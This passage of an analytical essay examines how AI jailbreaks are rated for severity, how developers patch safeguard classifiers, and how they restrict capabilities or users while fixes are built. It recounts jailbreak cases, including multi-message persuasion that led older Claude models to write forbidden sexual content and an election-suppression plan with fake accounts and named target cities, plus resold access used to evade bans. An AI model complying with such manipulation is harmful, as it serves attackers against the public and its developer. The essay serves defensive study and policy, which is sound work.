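If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the calculated level is a minimum, which the rater may raise but never lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output so dangerous that it calls for a response by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with others that are not yet fixed. The last example is hard to reconcile with the rule for zero capability gain, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing by itself could still be dangerous in combination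 with others, and a rater who stops at zero would not consider that.

The discoverability axis also means that a rating can change overnight, so every rating needs a date. A technique scores zero on this axis while a trusted researcher keeps it secret. If somebody posts it online the next day, it gets the full score, although neither the model nor the technique has changed.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, proposed a similar rating system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Its criteria closely follow Anthropic's draft.

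### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in free logging software used by a huge number of programs. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to identify this flaw, and rates the result at different times.

The example assumes that in December 2021 no other tool or model could find Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore large, since the attacker gets a way into much of the internet that nobody else has. If the technique finds only this one flaw, it scores zero for breadth, and the other two scores depend on how hard it is to use and who knows about it. Even if the total doesn't look alarming, the finding could justify raising the level, because Anthropic's example of an output that does so is a new, hard-to-find and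 critical vulnerability in widely used software.

Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak producing the same answer has a capability gain of zero, and scoring stops at CJS-0. The score would be the same even if the technique were a one-line prompt that anybody could copy from a forum. The rating has changed because attackers can now find the vulnerability without the model.

The Log4Shell example is clear-cut because the flaw went from unknown to universally known. Most real cases are less clear. An attacker may have a tool that finds the flaw some of the time, or a rival model that takes a week where the jailbroken one takes an hour. The rater then has to decide whether saving a week counts as a gain. Under the draft, speeding up experts does count, but raters could still disagree widely about how much.

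### How the CNAS axes differ

CNAS proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic's draft appeared:

- Universality runs from a jailbreak that works for a single prompt, through one that works for many prompts in one field, to one that works across several fields.
- Depth runs from a single exchange, through a longer conversation, to long tasks that the model carries out as an agent.
- Unlocks measures how dangerous the released content is, from things people can already get to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.
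- Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

The "unlocks" axis is close to Anthropic's "capability gain", and "diffusion" largely overlaps with "discoverability". CNAS doesn't add up the scores on the axes, and a low score on one doesn't end the assessment.

The CJS scale has no separate measure of depth, although capability gain would capture some of it, so depth probably deserves separate attention. Anthropic compared a state-sponsored spying operation that it disrupted in November 2025 with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The operation used 30 techniques, a similar number to many medium-risk attackers. But Claude had worked as an autonomous agent with little human help, and Anthropic's own risk-scoring method gave the attack the maximum score of 100. Counting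 the kinds of attack a jailbreak allows would similarly miss this difference.

The CJS scale and the CNAS axes can rank the same two jailbreaks in opposite orders. One jailbreak might be a publicly posted prompt that removes a model's refusals on nearly every subject and keeps working through long agent tasks, on a model no more capable than those anyone can download for free. The other might be a technique, known to one research team, that extracts expert-level attack code for one type of flaw in a single answer. On the CJS scale, the public prompt gets CJS-0 because it gives attackers nothing new, while the secret technique scores 4 for capability gain and so ranks higher. On the CNAS axes, the public prompt is at the top for universality, depth and diffusion, and the secret technique leads only on unlocks. An official who weighted the four axes equally would deal with the public prompt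 first.

In this case the CJS order is better, at least for cybersecurity. A prompt that gives people what they can already download is embarrassing for the developer, but blocking it would protect hardly anyone. The CNAS axes are more useful for showing an official that the developer's safeguards have failed completely, which is worth knowing before the developer releases a more capable model behind the same safeguards.

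### What software security can lend

The idea of a common score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 so that software makers, customers and regulators have a shared way to discuss how bad a flaw is. Anthropic modelled its scale, CJS, on CVSS. A CVSS base score rates the flaw itself, so Log4Shell, which got a 10 in 2021, still has a 10 today. CJS instead rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's options, so a jailbreak's score can change as those options change.

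Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research showing that security teams that choose which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone do no better than if they picked at random. The score leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can reach the affected system, and what depends on that system. A second measure, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, but it also leaves out what the affected system is for.

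Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) starts instead from the decision about how to respond. The user answers a short series of questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether an attacker could automate the attack, and the answers lead to an action. In the version from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, the actions range from monitoring the flaw to fixing it as soon as possible. Two organisations can reach different outcomes for the same flaw, since one may run the affected software on a test machine and the other in a hospital. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has formally replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with SSVC.

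Like CVSS, Anthropic's draft produces only a severity level. None of its four axes records whether anyone has used the jailbreak, so the result of the log search doesn't affect the total. A technique that a criminal group used last week can get the same score as one that nobody has used. A rater could raise the level because of real use, since Anthropic's list of reasons for doing so is open-ended, but the draft doesn't mention real use as a reason. This is the most surprising gap in the scale, since real use is the first thing someone following an SSVC-style process would check.

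The draft also includes little about where the model is deployed. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same technique is a different kind of event in a customer service chatbot than in a model with independent access to a company's live systems. The developer often can't see these circumstances, so the customer would have to assess them, but experience with CVSS suggests that most customers won't.

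### Who does the rating

Under the draft, a developer can rate a failure of its own safeguards. A low rating protects the developer's sales and reputation, and possibly its freedom to keep the model online. The stopping rule makes this conflict of interest worse, because a single judgement of zero capability gain decides the rating, and the developer usually runs the tests behind that judgement. The Amazon bypass would have been rated CJS-0 based on Anthropic's own comparison tests. The rule against lowering a rating offers little protection, since a developer that wants a low result can choose low scores at the start.

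The rival companies helping Anthropic draft the severity scale have some reason to check one another, but they all gain if the scale is lenient overall.

Software makers often score their own flaws, and an AI developer has to take part in the rating because it holds evidence nobody else has, including the logs and a version of the model without safeguards. Neither fact means the developer should rate the flaw alone. An outside tester could repeat the comparison with other models using only the prompts and ordinary access. FAR.AI already tests several companies' models under identical conditions, and AISI and CAISI test models before release.

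Resilient Cyber would rather give the scale itself to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, a project the author discloses having helped found. The industry seems to be moving toward a body run by developers instead. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight, possibly by early 2027. If that body took over jailbreak ratings, each developer would share the job of rating its own models' jailbreaks, but only with other developers.

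### A baseline that keeps moving

Because CJS compares a jailbreak with whatever else is available, ratings fall as other models improve. Suppose a company leaves a jailbreak open because it adds only slightly to what attackers can already do. The next company then compares its own jailbreak with this slightly higher baseline. After ten such rounds, attackers could be far more dangerous even though no jailbreak was rated above low. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep".

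A fixed baseline has the opposite problem, because it would keep rating a jailbreak as critical even after every attacker had a free tool that did the same thing. It would also put a careful company at a disadvantage against careless ones. The Frontier Model Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

A rater could score capability gain twice, once against today's tools and once against the tools available on a fixed date. The first score shows whether closing this gap would protect anyone now, and the second shows how far the general danger has grown, which no single developer can reverse by fixing its own model. Another way to resist the drift is to judge the safeguards separately from the jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a minimum standard that FAR.AI published with its leaderboard, made up of defences that leading developers already use. A company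 that falls below that standard has a problem even if its latest jailbreak rates CJS-0.

### Biology and sexual abuse imagery

Anthropic offers CJS only for cybersecurity, and some of its rules would give bad ratings in other fields. For example, the capability axis gives high scores to outputs that help experts, but much of the worry about biological weapons is about non-experts who might become dangerous with patient instruction. A jailbreak that turned a beginner into a competent technician would be alarming even if it offered nothing to a professional virologist.

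The stopping rule fails for sexual abuse imagery of children. Other tools can already produce such images, so the capability gain would be zero and the rating CJS-0. But each new image is itself a harm, whether or not another tool could have made it. The bug bounty company Intigriti notes that an exploit in ordinary software is a path to some further damage, while in an AI safety finding the prohibited output is often an end in itself. It recommends rewarding researchers for how severe, repeatable and exposed the harmful outcome is, not just for how clever the jailbreak was.

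The best reply is to keep separate scales and make their levels comparable, so that a "high" in biology calls for about as much urgency as a "high" in cybersecurity. This is hard, because someone would have to decide how many stolen databases are as bad as one usable step towards a pathogen. A single scale for every subject has its own problems, as another bug bounty programme's scoring formula shows.

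### What a sum can hide

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreaks on any subject from 0 to 10. The breadth of vendors and models affected makes up 40% of the score, flexibility across subjects 30%, and the danger of the output 30%. A jailbreak that works on every model and subject but produces nothing dangerous therefore scores 7, while one that gets the most dangerous output from one company's model on one subject scores a little over 3.

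Anthropic's scale avoids the first of these results through its stopping rule, but it can still produce the second. A jailbreak that gives experts a devastating new ability, but only against one target and by a secret method, can end up with a total no higher than that of a jailbreak with middling scores all round. Raters are allowed to raise the level partly to handle this case, but that helps only if they are willing to do it.

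Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which makes adding the scores more defensible than it looks. If each extra point stands for roughly the same multiple, such as three times as many targets or three times as many people able to use the technique, then adding points has the effect of multiplying the quantities behind them. Risk is usually estimated in a similar way, by multiplying how bad something is by how likely it is. But a score of zero on such a scale is equivalent to multiplying by one, so it would not cancel the other scores. The scale therefore needs its stopping rule, which gives CJS-0 to a jailbreak that adds nothing for attackers. If a rater sees even the slightest gain, the rule no longer applies, and a jailbreak that is public, effortless and broad gets high scores on three axes. This makes deciding whether a small gain is really zero the most consequential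 judgement on the scale.

Publishing the individual ratings next to the total, as CVSS does, is a simple partial remedy. A government official who saw only "CJS-2" might move on to the next case, but one who also saw a 4 for capability gain would know to ask what the model had produced.

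## Patching the safeguard

A developer that decides a jailbreak is worth fixing will usually try a patch first, because a patch can stop the known jailbreak while the model stays available. In most cases the developer patches a classifier rather than the model itself. Training the model to refuse more can change how it behaves on unrelated requests, so the developer would have to test everything again. A classifier is smaller and does only one job, so it is faster to retrain and easier to change back if something goes wrong.

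### How a patch is made

The developer starts with examples of the successful jailbreak from the report and from the search of its logs. There may be only one or two. A classifier trained on so few would learn to recognise their wording, and an attacker could get past it by rephrasing. The developer therefore has a language model write hundreds of variants that use the same technique to ask for different harmful things.

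Next, the developer trains the classifier on most of these variants, mixed with a large sample of ordinary requests. Without the ordinary requests, the classifier could learn to block anything that vaguely resembles the attack, such as every request that contains code.

The developer then tests the new classifier on variants held out of training. If all 300 attempts fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. But this applies only to variants like those tested, and an attacker may come up with something else.

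The test on ordinary traffic needs a much bigger sample, because false positives are rare. If the old classifier blocks one harmless request in 1,000 and the new one blocks two, a test on 1,000 requests will probably not reveal that the error rate has doubled. One solution is to run the new classifier on live traffic for a few days without letting it block anything, and count what it would have blocked.

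After releasing the patch, the developer keeps searching its logs for the technique and reads complaints from users. It also has to decide whether to announce the change. Anthropic had secretly limited Fable 5's use for AI research, and Goldman (2026) reported that the company walked back this policy a day after the model's launch.

### Research on rapid response

Researchers had put a lot of effort into defences meant to withstand every attack, but people had publicly broken some of the best ones within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), whose team included Anthropic researchers, proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed and getting good at quickly blocking other jailbreaks of the same kind. They also tested this approach.

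They tested the idea with six known attack strategies on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. Each model had a guard, which is a classifier that reads a request before the model does. The defenders saw one or a few successful examples of each strategy, and a language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants per strategy. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using this material:

- Retrain the guard on the examples, the variants and harmless requests.
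- Write text patterns that match the attacks, and block any request that fits one.
- Convert each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a simple classifier on those numbers.
- Show the guard the five past attacks most similar to the new request, without retraining it.
- Add an instruction to the end of the user's prompt that neutralises the attack.

Retraining the guard worked best. After it was trained on one example of each strategy, attacks using those strategies succeeded 99.6% less often than before. Altered versions that it had not been trained on succeeded 93.6% less often, so they kept about 16 times as much of their original success rate (6.4% versus 0.4%).

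Matching text patterns worked nearly as well as retraining when the attacker kept to the same strategy, but much worse on altered versions of it. A simple blocklist is a quick first fix that attackers will soon get around.

When the researchers retrained the guard on the observed examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest cut the remaining successes by about 40%, and some increases in capability made no difference.

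The experiment achieved these gains while blocking very few harmless requests, but there are reasons to expect more mistaken blocks in practice. The ordinary requests came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, in a version with inappropriate material filtered out. The filtering probably also removed many of the borderline requests that a new classifier is most likely to block by mistake. Peng and colleagues also note that the guard had probably never trained on this collection, so part of the result may come from the guard adapting to it.

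The attacks were also easier to block than real ones in one respect, because the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, while a real attacker can keep trying new ones against the patched guard until something works. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how a developer makes its patches may design attacks to evade the method.

A patch also cannot undo harm done before it arrives. Rapid response therefore suits misuse that takes many exchanges or does little damage each time it succeeds. It would help against someone who needs weeks of advice to build a weapon, provided the developer notices in the first few days, but not if a single answer were enough to cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues add that its effectiveness depends heavily on whether people first try a new jailbreak on trivial requests, such as getting the model to swear, because this gives the developer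 some warning.

The larger tests since then, by Cunningham and colleagues in January 2026 and by FAR.AI in July, measured how well safeguards resist attack but not how quickly or thoroughly developers repair them. The best-known figure for a real repair is Anthropic's for Fable 5, but it lacks the details that Peng and colleagues gave for their experiment.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores how likely each request is to be harmful and blocks those scoring above a threshold. Lowering the threshold is the quickest patch because it requires no training, but it blocks more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. The table shows how this might work for a hypothetical service that gets 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful.

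| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 850 | 150 | 0.5% | about 50,000 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 1.5% | about 150,000 |
| 0.3 | 990 | 10 | 5% | about 500,000 |

Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 blocks about 270 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 blocks 8,750 more. The number rises because the classifier catches the obvious attacks at higher thresholds, and the remaining attacks look a lot like ordinary requests.

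Retraining can avoid some of the added refusals of harmless requests because it changes the guard's scores. Peng and colleagues set the threshold of their retrained guard to refuse about as many harmless requests as the original. The large fall in successful attacks therefore came mostly from the guard getting better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary requests.

Small error rates matter here, as they do in the search of the logs, because harmful requests are so rare. On the imaginary service, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point would block another 100,000 harmless requests a day, a hundred times the number of harmful requests the service receives.

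A patch that blocks an extra 1% of requests affects more than 1% of users, because each person makes many requests. If the extra blocks fell at random, someone who sent 50 requests a day would have a 39% chance of hitting at least one, and a programmer whose coding agent sent 200 would have an 87% chance. In reality the blocks would cluster on people whose work resembles the attack. A patch against hacking might barely affect most users but make the model very annoying for programmers, which a developer would miss if it reported only the average block rate.

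A classifier that uses only the text of a request has to treat identical requests the same way, whatever its threshold. If the prompts in the Amazon report were ordinary defensive requests, as Moussouris argued, someone maintaining a program and someone planning to attack it could send Fable 5 exactly the same text. To block one and allow the other, the developer needs to know something about who is asking.

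### The Fable 5 patch

Anthropic says the classifier it trained while Fable 5 was offline blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a user whose harmless request is blocked by mistake usually still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts can still let a persistent attacker through. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 70 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Account monitoring should flag a person who triggers the classifier that often, and Anthropic says that what does get through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The bigger limitation is that the 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic gave no figure for altered versions of it, and Peng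 and colleagues found their own patches weakest against altered versions.

Anthropic also gave no figure for the extra false positives in routine coding, though it said it would keep refining the classifier. Coding is one of the main uses of Fable 5, so even a small increase would affect a lot of work. Without the figure, outsiders can't tell whether the patch's benefits outweigh the added false positives.

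The choice of fallback model makes the trade look worse. Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which answers them unless its own safeguards also block them. Opus 4.8 was one of the weaker models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's comparison tests. If those tests were right, the patch took almost nothing away from attackers who wanted what Amazon's researchers had obtained.

The patch may still have been worth making. It could also block related techniques that would reach abilities only Fable 5 has, though Anthropic has not published evidence of this. It probably helped get the export controls lifted, and for most users a model with more false positives is much better than no model. But that last benefit came from satisfying the government, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether a developer should make the same patch when nobody is threatening to keep its model offline.

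### Why patches fail

Patches probably fail most often because they block the reported technique but not its variants. The developer sees one successful attack and has to guess which similar attacks would also work, while the attacker can simply try them. The attacker also learns something from every blocked attempt about what the new classifier detects.

The people who found the original jailbreak are therefore well placed to check the repair, since they know what they would have tried next. A different test is a poor substitute for theirs. FAR.AI's searches in July found no universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but they relied on well-known techniques, so they could have missed the one AISI found in April even if it still worked. Repeating AISI's attack on the current safeguards, and then trying to adapt it, would test the repair much better.

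Patches can also stop working when the developer changes something else. A classifier retrained to catch a new jailbreak may get worse at catching old ones unless the old examples stay in its training data. Switching to a new model creates a similar problem. The first detector in Anthropic's two-stage system reads the model's internal activity, which differs between models, so the developer has to retrain it for each one. Software companies deal with this kind of problem through regression testing, in which they keep a test for every bug they fix and run all the tests before each release. A developer can do the same with old jailbreaks, and it takes little effort because the tests can run automatically.

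A recent complaint about Claude suggests that reported jailbreaks aren't always fixed. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an article in IEEE Spectrum, describes a security researcher who worked with Carnegie Mellon University's computer emergency response team and found seven ways to jailbreak language models. He reported the two that worked on Claude to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he retried one of them, called Inception, and says exactly the same prompts worked. He also says Anthropic did not answer his emails.

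Inception seems to be an old jailbreak. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* described a jailbreak with that name that worked on eight companies' services. The centre considered it low in severity by itself. The centre is also part of Carnegie Mellon, so this is very likely the same technique. If so, it had been public for more than a year and a half before the researcher's latest test.

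We have only the researcher's account, but if it is accurate, his original prompts worked, so Anthropic can't use the usual excuse that a new variant got past the patch. Anthropic may have fixed the problem in one model and lost the fix in a later one. Or it may have closed the report without fixing anything, perhaps because it thought the answers were harmless. These are different failures, and "resolved" could describe either. A more useful reply to the person who reported a jailbreak would name the models the developer retested, give the date, and say whether it tried any variants or only the reported prompts.

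### Leaving a low-severity bypass open

Sometimes a developer should not patch a jailbreak at all. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they can't easily get elsewhere, blocking it protects hardly anyone, while the patch's false positives affect legitimate users. The work also takes time away from more serious jailbreaks. And when a jailbreak is known, the developer knows what to look for in its logs. After a patch, the people who were using it may switch to a technique the developer has never seen.

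Anthropic's policy matches the response to the risk. Bianews' *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch investigation, reports that for lower-risk cases the company may mainly rely on closer monitoring. For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that somebody is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the jailbreak. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock.

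The TechCrunch investigation from August 2026 describes a gap left open in older Claude models. An independent researcher in Britain had found that persuasion over several messages could get these models to write explicit sexual content, which Anthropic's rules forbid. Opus 4.6 complied in all ten of TechCrunch's direct tests. The multi-message technique also worked on Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5. The newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 resisted it, but the older models stayed available to software developers without a fix.

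According to Bianews, Anthropic replied that it strengthens its safeguards with each new model and that adult or romantic roleplay makes up less than 0.1% of conversations with Claude. It also said that the failure doesn't mean Claude is equally weak in high-risk fields such as cyberattacks, which have their own protections. This last point is reasonable, because a classifier that looks for attack code doesn't get worse when the model writes erotica.

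The gap still matters more than its subject suggests, because many people use these models. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, Opus 4.6 received about 1.17 million requests in one day that August, and Haiku 4.5 reached 5 million. Claude's terms require users to be adults, but a 2025 Pew survey found that 3% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used it. Most of those teenagers probably did not use an old model through a programming interface, but they could come across one in another company's app.

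It is also doubtful that Anthropic weighed all this and chose to leave the gap open. The researcher had reported the problem through the company's bug bounty programme and by email, and the only replies in the emails TechCrunch saw were automatic. Someone may have read the report and decided it could wait, or nobody may have read it. A developer that leaves a jailbreak open on purpose should at least write down why, what it is monitoring, and what would make it decide to fix the problem.

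The developer should reconsider its response if there is evidence that the same model fails on other subjects. In October, two months after the TechCrunch report, *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described jailbreaking Opus 4.6 through a long conversation. The model wrote an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting in the midterm elections. The plan proposed 135 convincing fake TikTok personas and another 3,000 accounts to flood comment sections, and it named Detroit, Atlanta and Las Vegas as targets.

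The plan would have cost millions of dollars to carry out, and anyone with that much money could hire people to write a better one, so the capability gain was probably small. It also isn't clear that this jailbreak was related to the one TechCrunch had tested. But Anthropic's defence in August relied on separate protections for the most dangerous subjects, and a plan to keep people from voting is much more serious than erotica. Rating each jailbreak separately as low severity could hide a more general weakness in Opus 4.6. Anthropic had already released newer models that resisted at least one of the techniques, so it could have moved customers to those instead of repairing the old model one jailbreak at a time.

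## Restricting capabilities or users while a fix is built

People can keep using a jailbreak while the developer builds and tests a patch. In the meantime, the developer can limit what the model does or who may use it. Both measures can start quickly because the developer doesn't need to understand the jailbreak fully, but they also affect people who have never heard of the jailbreak.

### A catalogue from 2023

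In September 2023, O'Brien, Ee and Williams catalogued five classes of "deployment corrections", which are restrictions on a model already in use. Developers have since used some much more than others.

| Class | Examples from the catalogue | Use since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocking particular users or groups, or admitting only approved ones | Anthropic and OpenAI give approved users abilities that they withhold from ordinary accounts |
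| Frequency limits | Caps on prompts, users or applications | Common, but mainly to ration computing power |
| Capability limits | Filtering answers, shortening how much of a conversation the model can take in, limiting how independently it acts | Anthropic sends risky biology and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model |
| Use-case limits | Banning high-stakes applications, offering narrower versions, restricting tools such as web browsing | Developers' terms of use ban many applications |
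| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model, cutting the power, destroying the model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

Output filtering, now one of the main safeguards on the strongest models, was one of seven capability limits on the list. Another was training the model to lose a dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual training method, which rewards answers that people prefer, only steers a model away from dangerous answers. The ability remains, so a jailbreak can bring it out again.

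They expect developers to combine measures, and illustrate this with an imaginary company that raises its hourly limit on prompts. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and journalists discover that someone is using them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. It spends several months identifying the attackers before raising the limit again. The exemption works smoothly only for customers on the approved list, so a developer needs to draw up that list before anything goes wrong.

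### Limiting what the model does

The bluntest form of capability gating is to block a whole subject. An attacker can get past a classifier that blocks only dangerous biology questions by giving an innocent-sounding reason for asking. A classifier that blocks all biology is harder to evade, because someone who hides the subject completely will also struggle to get a useful answer. Blocking a subject slows anyone who needs detailed help with it, but does little about the parts of a plan outside that subject, such as raising money or buying equipment.

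The developer can send blocked requests to a fallback model instead of refusing them. This is easier on legitimate users, though a user who doesn't know about the switch may assume the weaker answer is the best one available. Rerouting protects against misuse only if the fallback model lacks the dangerous ability, and Opus 4.8, the fallback in Fable 5's June patch, had it.

Switching off tools such as web browsing or code execution slows attacks in which the model does most of the work itself, but it doesn't hinder someone who only wants instructions or attack code. API customers can also connect the model to their own tools, so this restriction works best against people who depend on the developer's app.

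A cap on requests slows misuse that needs volume, such as mass-producing disinformation or retrying a jailbreak until it works. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time, an attacker needs 70 attempts for an even chance of success, which would take a week under a cap of ten requests a day. That cap would also make the model useless to a programmer whose coding agent sends 200 requests a day. It would be better to count only the requests that a classifier blocks, and lock an account for the rest of the day after ten of them. Someone with seven accounts could still make all 70 attempts in one day, and no cap helps when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

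The developer can also end conversations after a fixed number of exchanges. This disrupts jailbreaks that rely on gradual persuasion, such as the ones journalists used on older Claude models, but not a jailbreak that fits into one prompt. Legitimate users with long tasks would have to explain their work again in each new conversation.

### Fable 5's biology block

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. This was a precaution, not a response to a jailbreak, but after a serious bypass a developer would also block a whole subject and then narrow the block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic blocked so much because the model outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and because the company's assessments found that it could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. Waiting for a more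 precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

Precision is difficult here because medical research often involves dangerous material. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that work could look a lot like a request for help with a poison.

On 7 August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the block. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and then retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the fallback model. Fable 5 now answers questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and helps doctors with more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design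 still go to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 therefore "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

The 85% figure also implies that, by Anthropic's later standard, Fable 5 could safely have answered roughly 85 of every 100 biology requests that Anthropic had been diverting. The diversion usually did little harm to each user, since Opus 5 is a capable model. The change's effect on safety is less clear. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful requests and dual-use research, but it published no figure for how many get through.

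Most of the benefit also went to people the weaker model already served fairly well. Someone who wants a blood test explained can get a good answer from Opus 5, while a virologist who needs Fable 5 still can't use it for work. A better classifier can't help the virologist if an attacker could send the same request, so the developer has to know who is asking.

### Limiting who can use the model

A ban is the simplest user restriction, and it doesn't affect other users. It works well against a person who can't easily get another account. But the developer can ban someone only after noticing the misuse, and on a service that asks for little more than an email address, that person can be back within minutes.

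An allowlist limits access to users the developer has approved. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the early-access programme for Mythos, works this way. O'Brien and colleagues saw an advantage in such lists because a developer can keep serving approved users while cutting off everyone else. In June, the US government similarly let approved organisations regain Mythos 5 before the public regained Fable 5. An allowlist also creates disputes over who belongs on it, such as the White House's quarrel with Anthropic over a telecommunications firm in Glasswing, which was unrelated to jailbreaks.

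OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is open to individuals as well as organisations. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who provide further evidence that they work in cyber defence. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced the first organisations to join, which ranged from open-source security teams to large enterprises. OpenAI said the principle is to give defenders broad access that grows with "trust, validation, and safeguards".

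Anthropic has a similar arrangement for biology. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, so the virologist who can't use Fable 5 for work has a way to get Mythos instead.

An identity check is useful mainly because it lets a developer ban a person and not just an account. People who have handed over a government ID also have more to lose if they misuse the model. But the check doesn't show what they intend to do. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, an application form for businesses and security practitioners, asks for identification and a professional reason for using the models. OpenAI concedes on the form that these measures won't prevent all misuse.

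Attackers could also break into approved customers' accounts. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company decides for this reason not to keep its model available to approved customers during an emergency. OpenAI has since taken a step to reduce this risk. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a passkey held on a physical device, so a stolen password is no longer enough. Members who don't comply go back to the standard level of access.

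### Where identity checks fail

Passkeys help keep thieves out of an account, but they don't prevent a member from selling access to it. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents and said that some attackers were using illicitly resold access to models, according to CyberScoop. A reseller can open or buy many accounts and pass customers' requests through them, so the developer has the details of the reseller or the account's seller, but not the attacker's. If the developer bans one account, the reseller moves the customers to another. The developer can look for accounts that are active around the clock or that switch between unrelated tasks, though a busy company's account may look similar.

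Many people use a model through another company's app and have no account with the model's developer. O'Brien and colleagues note that these users are hard to identify unless the app's owner checks who they are and shares the information. Otherwise, the developer must either leave the attacker alone or cut off the whole app. The app can solve this by attaching a code to each user's requests, which lets the developer block one person without learning that person's name. This requires the app's owner to set up the codes honestly, which an owner who profits from the misuse may not do.

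Identity checks also exclude honest people. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, by the market research firm Forrester, describes a check for organisations that build on OpenAI's models. Forrester expected that developers would have to show a government photo ID from a permitted country and prove that they belong to the organisation. A student, an independent researcher or someone from a country that isn't permitted could fail this check without having done anything wrong. Nationality is a particularly crude measure of risk, and in June Anthropic couldn't check it quickly enough to comply with the government's order.

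Other users also lose out, because outsiders find many of the flaws. An independent researcher discovered that persuasion over several messages worked on older Claude models. Volunteers also maintain much of the free software that companies depend on. OpenAI's decision to admit open-source teams helps. Developers could go further and accept a record of past vulnerability reports in place of an employer, since that record is better evidence of good intentions than a job title.

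### Grok's image editing in January 2026

X, Elon Musk's social network, tried restricting both capabilities and users within a week in January 2026. The month before, Musk's company xAI had added image editing to Grok, the chatbot built into X. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that this made abuse much easier. Previously, someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a real person had to find a specialised tool, upload a photo, generate the image and publish it somewhere else.

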